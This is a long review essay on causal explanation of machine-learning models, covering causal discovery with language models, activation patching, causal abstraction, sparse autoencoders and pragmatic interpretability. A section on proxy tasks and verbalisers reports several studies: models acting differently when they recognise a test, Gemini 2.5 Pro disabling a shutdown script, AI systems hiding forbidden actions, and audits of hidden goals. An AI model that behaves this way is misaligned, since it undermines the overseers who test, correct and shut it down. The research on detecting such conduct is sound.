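Experts can often rule out graphs that data cannot. They may know which of two events came first, or that a correlation comes from how someone collected the data. Bjøru and colleagues made age and gender independent in their model, although the two are correlated in the celebrity photographs, because they judged the correlation spurious. Data can show that such a judgement is wrong if it implies an independence that does not hold, but data cannot distinguish between equivalent graphs.

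Even the right graph does not determine every counterfactual, but it may allow useful bounds. Suppose that a different lender approves 30% of applicants with low incomes and 60% of those with high incomes, and that nothing confounds the comparison. Then between about 43% and 86% of the refused low earners would have been approved with a high income, but the exact share cannot be determined from these rates.

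Refused applicants make up 70% of low earners. At least 60% − 30% = 30% of low earners would be approved only with a high income, and the share could be as high as 60% if everyone approved on a low income would be refused on a high one. Therefore, between 30/70 and 60/70 of refused low earners, or 43% to 86%, would have been approved with a high income. If the lender also knows that a higher income never hurts an application, the share is 30/70, or 43%.

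This calculation required only a graph and one fact about the direction of an effect, without any equations. In larger models, such bounds take a lot of computation. *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI* presents a way to approximate them more accurately and with less computation than earlier techniques.

### Graphs from language models

Language models are trained on text about far more subjects than any one expert has studied. Several research groups have used them to fill in the missing arrows in causal graphs, with results that depend on the task.

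One task, Corr2Cause, tests whether language models can reason from stated correlations to causes. Each puzzle lists which abstract variables are correlated or independent and asks whether a causal claim holds in every causal graph that fits. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar report F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted claims that are valid with the share of valid claims that the model accepts. Out of 100, random guessing scored 20 and GPT-4 scored 29. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 66 with a single prompt that described the PC algorithm, and 84 when the researchers gave it each stage as a separate prompt. This is a large improvement, but ordinary software can already run the PC algorithm, and even a model with a perfect score could not tell from the correlations alone which of several equivalent graphs is correct.

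Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that training and prompting have a built-in limit. As puzzles get longer, the descriptions of two different graphs become almost identical. They prove that a certain kind of predictor cannot give two such descriptions clearly different scores. The proof applies to language models only if training barely changes their internal representations.

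Roy and Parbhoo instead ask a language model simple questions, such as whether one variable would change if someone set another. A separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each candidate graph. On puzzles with up to 24 variables, this method outperformed models trained for the task by an average of 24%. However, the correct answer to every puzzle was "no", so a program that rejected every claim would have scored perfectly. The language model's answers also come from the puzzle's text, not from an experiment. Roy and Parbhoo illustrate their method with a chain and a fork, but the two are equivalent, so with abstract variables the language model could only guess between them.

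Using knowledge of real subjects is more promising. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy* (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares graphs from several methods with two drawn by experts. One expert graph covers the energy that children with cerebral palsy use when walking, and the other covers how their walking changes after surgery. In some tests, the language model could also consult a collection of more than 2,500 medical papers. The F1 scores here are out of 1.

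| Method | Energy use | Walking after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm, from patient data | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash, with descriptions of the variables | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| The same model with RAPTOR, which retrieves summaries of papers | 0.83 | 0.62 |

The language model came much closer to the experts' graphs than the PC algorithm did. Retrieval helped with one graph but not with the other. In the best result for energy use, the model found 29 of the experts' 30 arrows and added 11 others. A paper may report a correlation or an indirect effect, either of which a language model can mistake for a direct effect. Batool and colleagues removed the two papers containing the experts' graphs from the collection, but the model may have seen them in training. The comparison measures agreement with the experts, who could also be wrong.

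Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, argue that language models should never decide whether a causal relationship exists or which direction it runs. They find that the models' causal judgements depend on word order, irrelevant details and the distance between two terms in a text. They also show that putting parts of the correct answer into the prompt can inflate results, and suggest that this partly explains the favourable findings in much of the literature.

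Their theoretical arguments are weaker. They point out that a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal model predicts each variable from its direct causes. But any probability distribution, including one that a causal model produced, can be written as predictions of each variable from all the earlier ones, so this form does not show what the language model has learned. They also object to adding a language model's output to a score such as the BIC. Adding the logarithm of a prior probability to the logarithm of a likelihood is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, but the output has to be a reasonable probability, and they are right that many methods do not ensure this.

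Wu and colleagues instead propose using a language model to suggest graphs, then scoring them against the data. In their experiments, this found better graphs than traditional discovery methods or earlier methods based on language models. It avoids errors that can be detected from the data, but it cannot distinguish between two graphs with the same score. For the lender's two variables, someone still has to judge whether income causes savings, and a language model's judgement may be as good as the lender's.

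### What would settle whether usable graphs are available

A good way to test whether a graph is good enough for an explanation is to compute the explanation under each graph that remains plausible. If the answers agree, it does not matter which graph is right. Counting correct arrows is a poor test because the number of errors does not show how much they change the explanation. When everyone's income becomes 2, reversing the only arrow between income and savings changes the effect of income on the lender's score from 4 to 0. But ignoring every link between concepts in the age classifier's causal model changed the estimate for the whole group by less than 0.01.

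If they disagree, the best evidence would come from new experiments. Researchers could get causal graphs from experts, discovery algorithms and language models, use each graph to predict the effects of interventions, and then carry out those interventions. The results would have to be unavailable when the language models were trained. For the lender, researchers could simply follow the savings of people randomly chosen to receive extra income. Accurate predictions across many subjects would show that usable graphs are available for explanations about groups. Explanations about individuals would still need bounds or further assumptions.

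## The view that explanation is the causal structure inside the network

The causal graph of a neural network is known. Its designers chose which activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) feed into which others, and training set the weights of those connections. Anyone with the model file can change an activation, run the rest of the network and see the effect. Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore argue in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) that the usual obstacles to causal inference, which come from what researchers cannot observe, do not arise.

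Attribution methods compare runs of a program on altered inputs. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to changes inside the network.

The hard part is finding a description that people can understand. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 117 million parameters. A list of all its multiplications would be a complete causal account of any output, but useless to a reader. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), which sets out the current form of the theory, compares the task to describing the weather or an economy, where people group a huge number of small variables into a few large ones. Researchers can test a summary of a network much more strictly than one of the weather or an economy, because they can measure and alter every small variable in the network exactly.

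The internal steps can also affect how a network behaves on new inputs. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses a request. It may have represented the request as toxic or reacted to something that often accompanies toxic requests, such as the mention of a demographic group. A model that refuses for the first reason is more likely to behave well on unfamiliar requests.

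### Indirect effects in a network with two hidden units

Suppose that the lender's program is a small network with two hidden units:

h1 = X1 + X2

h2 = X1 − X2

f = 2·h1 − 2·h2

The income terms cancel, so the score is still 4·X2. For the applicant with income 2 and savings 3, the hidden units are 5 and −1, and the score is 12.

Each hidden unit is a mediator between the application and the score. The indirect effect of a mediator z is the change in the output when z takes the value it would have had with a different input, while the actual input stays the same:

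IE = f(x, do(z = z′)) − f(x)

(Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign.) If the applicant's savings were 4, h1 would be 6. Setting h1 to 6 and leaving h2 at −1 gives a score of 2·6 + 2 = 14, so the indirect effect through h1 is 2. The table shows this result and similar ones.

| Change to the application | Change in score | Effect through h1 alone | Effect through h2 alone |
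|---|---|---|---|
| Savings from 3 to 4 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Income from 2 to 4 | 0 | +4 | −4 |

Changing the income field doesn't change the score, but the second row shows that income does affect the hidden units. Its effects follow two paths through the network and cancel at the output.

The indirect effects add up to the total here because the network is linear, but in other networks they may not. Suppose that an output is the product of two units, and a change of input raises both units, and therefore the output, from 0 to 1. Inserting only one of the new values into the original run leaves the output at 0, so each unit has an indirect effect of 0. If one unit is instead reset to 0 in the changed run, the output falls from 1 to 0, so each unit has an indirect effect of 1. Vig and colleagues define indirect effects in the first way and *Causal Abstraction* in the second, so figures from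 different studies are not always comparable.

### Activation patching

Activation patching measures indirect effects in networks that are too large to work through by hand. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for people outside the field, describes an experiment with two prompts and three runs:

1. Run the network on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris". Save the activations.
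2. Run it on a similar target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one word position with the saved activation from the source prompt.

If the third run shifts towards "Paris", the patched activation was enough to change the answer in this context. Researchers repeat the third step across layers, positions and pairs of prompts to find where the relevant information is. They often measure the shift using the difference between the network's raw scores for the two answers. If nothing changes, the information may be elsewhere, or the activation may matter only in combination with others. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works out which interactions researchers can miss when they patch one place at a time.

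Activation patching is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation or causal mediation analysis, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). Some researchers also use "patching" for simpler ablations, which replace an activation with zero or with its average.

Ablations reveal less than patching in values from chosen applications. The average of h1 is 0, and setting h1 to 0 reduces the applicant's score from 12 to 2. This shows that the unit affects the score, but not what information it carries. Patching shows that h1 responds to both income and savings.

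### Gender bias in GPT-2

Researchers were already switching individual neurons on and off in the late 2010s. According to Mueller and colleagues, it was the 2020 study by Vig and colleagues that made causal experiments on networks' internals widely popular. It treated neurons and attention heads as mediators of gender bias. (An attention head is a component that moves information between words.)

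One of the prompts was "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% as the next word and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When the researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change,

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

They measured a neuron's indirect effect by keeping the word "nurse" but giving the neuron the value it had taken for "man". For the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its original value. They ran the neuron experiments on 2,873 prompts, made from 17 templates and 169 professions. For attention heads, they used sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she".

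The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were in two middle layers. Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them, and more than half of these were in the word embeddings or the first layer. A copy of the network with random weights had a total effect of 0.12 on the profession prompts, compared with 112 for the trained one, so the bias came from training.

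However, the other 134 heads may still have effects. Vig and colleagues found that many heads reduced the effect, so some may cancel each other out, as h1 and h2 do for income.

The neurons also seemed to reinforce one another. Their separate effects in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, but patching them all together had an effect of 112.3. Some of this gap may come from measuring effects on a ratio. If seven neurons each double the ratio independently, each has an effect of 1 and their sum is 7, but together they multiply the ratio by 128, for an effect of 127. However, Vig and colleagues report that their results were robust to other ways of measuring the effects.

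Using "man" as the comparison is also a problem. A language model without stereotypes about nurses should still assign "he" a higher probability after "man", so the components that carry this effect may represent gender in general and not only the stereotype.

The heads' effects were similarly concentrated in two other models that, like GPT-2, predict text from left to right. The results were mixed for BERT and its relatives, which fill in missing words.

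### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An indirect effect shows that a part of a network matters, but not what that part computes. To find out, researchers can use causal abstraction, which compares the network with a small causal model that people can read. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate their three-stage method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z.

1. Write down a hypothesis as a causal model. Here, the network might first compute S = x + y and then add z.
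2. Choose a location L in the network that might hold S.
3. Test the choice with interchange interventions. Run the network on a base input, but replace the activation at L with the one from a second input, the source. Make the same swap for S in the causal model, and check whether the outputs agree.

If the base is (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6, and the source is (4, 5, 6), then S in the causal model becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also gives 12 after the swap, the hypothesis has passed one test. But the network would give 12 if L held the sum of any two of the numbers, because each number in the source is 3 higher than in the base. A source of (4, 7, 9) would produce a different output for each pair.

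| What L holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

If the outputs agree for every pair of inputs, and the network represents z separately in a second location that passes the same test, the causal model is an abstraction of the network. Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of N swaps for which the network and the causal model agree:

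IIA = (1/N) · Σ 1[ Network(b, L ← s) = Causal model(b, S ← s) ]

Here b is the base and s is the source. The score applies to one causal model and one choice of location, and a different causal model might score equally well.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were complicated and used quantifiers such as "every" and "not every". A network based on BERT got 88.5% of the test questions right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46.3%. The researchers' causal model computed the relation between matching phrases and combined the results. They took 1,000 examples, made about a million swaps for each location they tested, and looked for the largest group of examples in which the network and the causal model agreed on every swap. For almost every step in the causal model,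 they found a sizeable group for BERT and a much smaller one for the LSTM. This suggests that BERT did better partly because it had learned something like the causal model's procedure, though only for some inputs.

They also trained probes, which are classifiers for detecting information in a network's activations. Probes could detect the relation between two noun phrases almost everywhere they looked, but swaps showed that the network used this information in only a few places. Likewise, a probe could read the applicant's income perfectly from the hidden units of the lender's network, since (h1 + h2)/2 = X1, even though the network's output does not depend on income.

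### When a causal model fits only partly

A causal model with an accuracy of 70% might be mostly right, or it might be a misleading description of what the network does. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, met this ambiguity when they trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The network always gave the right answer, and they tested several hypotheses about each of its 12 layers.

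Up to layer 4, swaps could change each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the complete sum was left. The layers in between matched none of the partial hypotheses well. Of the partial sums, x + y matched best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its computation at y can use x but not z.

The complete sum passed every test at every layer, but it was the least informative hypothesis. It makes no claim about intermediate steps, so any set of activations that carries all the information needed for the answer will pass.

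Pîslar and colleagues therefore allowed different causal models to describe different inputs, and left the rest unexplained. In some of their comparisons on a second task, with 64 logical expressions, no single causal model accounted for more than about half of the inputs without a failed swap. One combination accounted for 75%, and another for 88%. The method assigns inputs to causal models according to which swaps succeed, so someone still has to work out what the inputs in each group have in common.

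### Which parts of a network to study

The choice of mediator affects how readable an explanation is and how much work it takes to find. This table compares the main types, mostly following Mueller and colleagues.

| Mediator | How readable it is | Cost of searching | Training needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | Poor, because a layer holds many kinds of information | Low, as there are few layers | No |
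| Neuron | Often poor, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things | One run per neuron for each input, which is slow in large networks | No |
| Attention head | Mixed; some have recognisable jobs, but most have more than one | Lower than for neurons, as there are far fewer heads | No |
| Direction (a weighted sum of neurons) | Often good, because it can stand for one concept | Too many to try them all | Usually |
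| Subspace (several directions together) | Good if it matches a variable in a clear hypothesis | Too many to try them all | Usually, with a hypothesis or labelled data |

The lender's network shows why researchers look beyond neurons. Neither hidden unit stands for income or savings alone, but two directions do:

(h1 + h2)/2 = X1 and (h1 − h2)/2 = X2

A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction and only a few are active at once. Some concepts need more than one direction. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

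To change only the savings direction, a researcher has to change both neurons together. Setting savings to 4 for the applicant with income 2 makes the hidden units 6 and −2. For someone with income 0, the same change makes them 4 and −4. Both people score 16. An ordinary intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, but here the new value of each neuron depends on the income the network already represents.

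Earlier versions of causal abstraction could not describe such changes, because they required each variable in the causal model to have a separate group of neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues removed this restriction by allowing interventions that modify a neuron's equation instead of replacing it with a constant.

They also show that three operations are enough to turn the variables of a detailed causal model into those of a simpler one: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and treating different values as the same. For example, one can start from the two directions in the lender's network, ignore income, and treat all savings of 4 or more as "enough". This leaves a readable rule, which is to approve applicants who have enough savings.

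Distributed alignment search, described in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds such directions automatically by learning a rotation of the activations. Training adjusts the rotation until swaps in the new coordinates have the effects that a causal model predicts. In the lender's network, a rotation of 45 degrees would separate income from savings.

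The search can only test hypotheses that someone has thought of. Mueller and colleagues describe how researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello first looked for a representation of black and white pieces. Later work found that the network kept track of "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces" instead, so the colour that counts as "mine" changes every turn.

### Why sparse autoencoders need interventions

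A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without a hypothesis about what they mean. It has an encoder that turns a layer's activations, h, into a much longer list of features, and a decoder that tries to rebuild h from them. Training minimises

‖dec(enc(h)) − h‖ + λ·‖enc(h)‖₁

added up over many inputs. The first term measures the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises the total size of the features, which keeps most of them at zero for any given input. λ sets the balance between the two. People, or another language model, then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

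This formula does not include the network's output, so a feature can help rebuild the activations without affecting what the network does. An autoencoder trained on the lender's hidden units would have to encode income, because savings alone are not enough to rebuild h1 and h2. Someone might correctly label one of its features "income" but wrongly conclude that the lender's decisions depend on income.

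Joshi and colleagues therefore place sparse autoencoders on the lowest level of Pearl's ladder, association. They place automatic feature labels there too, because a label can correctly predict when a feature will be active on new text without showing that the feature has any effect.

An intervention can supply the missing evidence. If a researcher raises the income direction by 2 and runs the rest of the lender's network, both hidden units rise by 2 and the score stays the same. Raising the savings direction by 1 increases h1 by 1, reduces h2 by 1 and adds 4 to the score. Researchers have run similar tests on language models, for example by strengthening a feature that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. In one comparison that Mueller and colleagues cite, removing autoencoder features was significantly more effective than removing neurons.

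Autoencoders never rebuild activations perfectly, so even a full set of tested features gives only an approximate description of the network.

### What input attribution cannot show

Geiger, Lu and colleagues accept that attribution methods can measure causal effects, but object that a single number gives too little information about a part of a network. In their experiments on sentence pairs, integrated gradients gave high scores to locations where activation swaps had worked and low scores where they had not. But only the swaps could show what the activations at the important locations represented.

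Attribution to the input leaves out even more. Suppose a second lender's network has one hidden unit, h = X2, and computes f = 4·h. It gives every applicant the same score as the first lender's network, so an attribution method that looks only at inputs and outputs must explain both networks in the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues consider it an advantage that LIME works without access to a model's internals, but *Causal Abstraction* argues that LIME's simple surrogate therefore reveals nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input and output.

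For the rejected applicant, this difference doesn't matter. Both networks ignore the income field, and attribution shows this without access to their weights. The difference matters to a developer who plans to change the network. Suppose that the first lender compresses its network to save memory, and the weight on h1 falls from 2 to 1.5. The formula becomes

f = 1.5·(X1 + X2) − 2·(X1 − X2) = 3.5·X2 − 0.5·X1

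The two routes no longer cancel, so a higher income now lowers an applicant's score. A similar change to the second lender's network would alter the weight on savings but could not make the score depend on income. A developer could use attribution to detect the problem after the change, but could have predicted it by studying the hidden units beforehand.

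## The view that explanations should be judged by their use

On the pragmatic view of interpretability, an explanation is good if it helps someone do something, such as fix a bug, monitor a system or think of a hypothesis, whether or not it describes the causes of the output. For example, a developer who detects the fault in the compressed network by attribution may not need to study its hidden units.

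Even a correlation can be useful in this sense. A privacy officer would learn from the income probe that anyone with access to the hidden units' activations in the lender's model can recover an applicant's income, even though the probe does not explain the score.

Joshi and colleagues criticise the pragmatic view, which they trace to philosophers such as John Dewey and to earlier research on explainable machine learning that evaluated explanations by their purpose.

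### Proxy tasks

Some of the view's best-known supporters once aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped. Sparse autoencoders still reconstructed activations with significant errors, which showed no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate, so causal experiments on the parts give unclear results. The behaviour that worried the team most had also come to involve large models, long written reasoning and tool use. They still consider complete reverse-engineering a reasonable bet, but only one of several.

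They propose that researchers choose a "North Star", a real goal such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested, and then a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal.

Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. It had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector (a direction in the model's activations) that represented awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the field's years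 of effort, and the researchers' understanding of what was happening inside the model was very incomplete.

The DeepMind team had learned a similar lesson from its own research on sparse autoencoders in 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations with a given number of active features, but found that proxy tasks were a better guide to what the tool was good for. The team had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. But autoencoders were good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as internal signals of whether a model knows any facts about a person or place.

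Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest methods first. They investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation.

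Both investigations used causal interventions, subtracting a vector and rewriting a prompt, and the researchers drew their conclusions from what changed. They didn't explain the steps inside the network that produced the change, which can leave a gap even in a successful project. Nanda and colleagues say that a core difficulty in the work on test awareness is checking that a change in behaviour is not a side effect of the steering. It is therefore still a causal question whether the 8% reflects what Sonnet 4.5 does when it believes nobody is testing it.

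A proxy can also stop tracking the goal once people optimise for it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that could score very well on a benchmark but miss any real strategic deception, because it only catches a model when the model writes something like "I should lie now". *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports their approach, considers this the risk that affects every part of the approach.

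Another objection is that important discoveries rarely start from a measurable task. A commenter on the post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of their theories before developing them. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though they disagree among themselves about how many. But they think such work already attracts more people than its results justify, because researchers enjoy it.

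### Putting a network's activity into words

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks' mechanisms fully. It now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models are thinking at other levels of detail.

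One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Researchers have found it difficult to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but they have made faster progress on tools that translate internal activity into text.

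Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

activation → verbaliser → text → reconstructor → rebuilt activation

The verbaliser describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

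This training has the same drawback as training a sparse autoencoder. A description of the lender's hidden units would have to include income, even though income does not affect the score.

The description could also be false. The verbaliser might write "income 3, savings 2" for the rejected applicant, who has income 2 and savings 3. If the reconstructor had learned to swap the two words back, the rebuilt activation would be just as accurate. Starting from copies of a language model makes such a private code less likely, because the words begin with their ordinary meanings, but one could still develop even if reconstruction is accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not explicitly reward explanations for being faithful or even readable.

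The researchers judge the tool largely by what it can do. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, including changing the prompts. On a benchmark that required AI agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those using baseline methods, and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data.

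Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on tools that put activations into words, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that such a tool can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to help people monitor. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a single description, but less serious for an investigator who treats the description as a lead and tests it with an experiment.

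### A bank and a diabetes study

How much an explanation needs to be checked depends on its intended use. Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that scientists can use explanations of models to explore the systems the models represent. The paper appeared in *Minds and Machines* in 2022 as *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Carloni and colleagues draw on the paper's contrast between a bank and a study of diabetes.

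At the bank, the model's output is the decision. If savings of 4 would change the output to an approval, they would change the bank's decision too, so the counterfactual explanation is a reliable guide to what the bank would do with such an application.

Wachter and colleagues trained a model on the health records of Pima women and calculated that one woman's diabetes risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. This counterfactual describes the model, which only approximates the body. Her real risk might not have changed, since insulin could be a sign of the disease or share a cause with it. Zednik and Boelsen see counterfactuals like this as imperfect guides that scientists can use to form hypotheses and then test them.

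The same formula can play both roles. "Savings of 4 would have been enough" is true of the lender's decisions. But if an economist fits 4·X2 to records of who repaid, the same statement is only a guess about borrowers, because thrift may explain both their saving and their repayment.

A guess can still help a laboratory choose which experiments to run. If the laboratory can run only ten out of thousands, a method that picks successful ones more often than the scientists do would be worth using even if most of its suggestions failed. Carloni and colleagues nevertheless prefer building explanations on causal concepts from the start, because they think this is more likely to lead to reliable systems.

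### Experiments with people

If explanations exist to be used, researchers can test them on users. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system that judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. The volunteers saw either counterfactual explanations (like "if he had drunk less, he would have been under the limit"), causal explanations ("he was over the limit because he drank a lot"), or descriptions that explained nothing. "Causal" here refers to the word "because", and writing the explanations did not require an SCM.

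Volunteers who saw counterfactual explanations predicted the system's decisions more accurately than those who saw no explanation, but no more accurately than those who saw causal explanations. The counterfactual group still reported more satisfaction and trust than the causal group.

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions in familiar and unfamiliar domains* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports four experiments with a total of 731 people. The familiar domain was again alcohol and driving, and the unfamiliar one was chemical safety. People rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones. The two led to equally accurate predictions of the AI's decisions, but people who had seen counterfactuals were more accurate when making their own decisions. This difference between the tasks supports the pragmatists' point that an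 explanation's quality depends on the task.

Later work has tried explaining several similar cases with one counterfactual. In an experiment with 207 people, *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) found that this modestly improved participants' understanding of an AI system.

Explanations can also give people false beliefs. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions about the world?*, ran two experiments with a total of 364 people. After reading counterfactual explanations of an AI's predictions, people became more likely to believe that the features it used were causes in the real world. They were treating a case like Zednik and Boelsen's diabetes study as if it were like their bank example. Telling people that such systems capture correlations, which are not necessarily causal, weakened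 the effect.

Satisfaction with an explanation is a poor substitute for any of these measurements. Carloni and colleagues cite a pilot study in which people's preferences depended on the explanation's format, and a clearer layout does not make an explanation more accurate. A lender that chose explanations by customer ratings might pick the ones customers liked best, even if customers learned no more from them than from others.

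### What success on a proxy can show

Joshi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful without a causal account. They cite evidence that concepts taken from a chess program have improved grandmasters' play, and that steering vectors can make language models refuse requests. But many such successes do not last when conditions change. Researchers have edited a fact in a language model and then seen the old answer return when someone rephrased the question, and probes that were accurate on one dataset have failed on another.

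They reply to Nanda and colleagues that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. For example, suppose a developer wants a probe for savings in the lender's network and tests three candidates on applicants who all have an average income of 0. For these applicants, h1 equals savings and h2 equals minus savings, so all three predict savings perfectly.

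| Probe for savings | Result when income is 0 | Reading for income 2 and savings 3 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | Always correct | 5 |
| −h2 | Always correct | 1 |
| (h1 − h2)/2 | Always correct | 3 |

More applicants with average incomes would not help the developer choose. One applicant with a different income would.

Joshi and colleagues interpret the poor results of sparse autoencoder probes in the same way. The training data did not determine which features would keep working on new data, so the failure was predictable. They conclude that researchers should constrain and evaluate autoencoders better rather than discard them.

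Taken literally, their condition is too strict for a proxy. A test that eliminates half of the rival explanations still provides evidence. Nanda and colleagues also tell researchers to keep asking how their proxy could mislead them and what would happen on different data, which is how the developer would discover the problem with h1. The remaining disagreement is about how to choose those tests. Someone who knows that h1 adds income to savings knows to vary income, while someone who has only the probe's score has to think of it by luck or try many tests. Trying many tests may work well for today's models, but nobody can yet test the future models that Nanda and colleagues ultimately care about.

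### Evidence that could decide between the two sides

Both sides could accept a test of predictions, since Nanda and colleagues want to judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on tasks, and Joshi and colleagues claim that their approach can reveal failures before deployment. Researchers could ask two groups to forecast where a set of probes, edits and steering vectors that work on a proxy task will fail, for example on rephrased prompts or on the next version of the model. One group would have the results of varied behavioural tests, while the other would use the same resources to work out why each method succeeds. Clearly better forecasts from the second group would show that causal understanding has practical value, but if they were no better, the pragmatists could reasonably say that the extra work had not helped.

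Models with a secret that the experimenters know would make good test cases. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers tried to discover it. Discovering the goal requires some understanding of the model, and the researchers' answer can be checked against the actual goal.

The contest would also need controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it involved many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number. Attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If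 a method seems as informative about a random network as about a trained one, its plausible explanations are not evidence that it helps anyone understand the trained one.

The amount of work a causal account requires also matters, and it may be falling. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata believes that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents the overall argument as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could study neurons directly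 instead of training an autoencoder first.

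## Which values should replace the features an attribution leaves out

Anyone who uses Shapley values has to decide what it means to leave a feature out. The method adds features one at a time, so it needs outputs for incomplete inputs, but the lender's program can't score an incomplete application. If only the applicant's income is included, the program still needs a number for savings, and the choice of that number affects the Shapley values of both features.

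The usual solution is to average the output over many replacement values. If S is the set of features that keep their real values x_S, there are three common rules for this average, v(S):

- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The replacements come from cases that share the known values. For an applicant with income 2, they are the savings of people whose income is 2.
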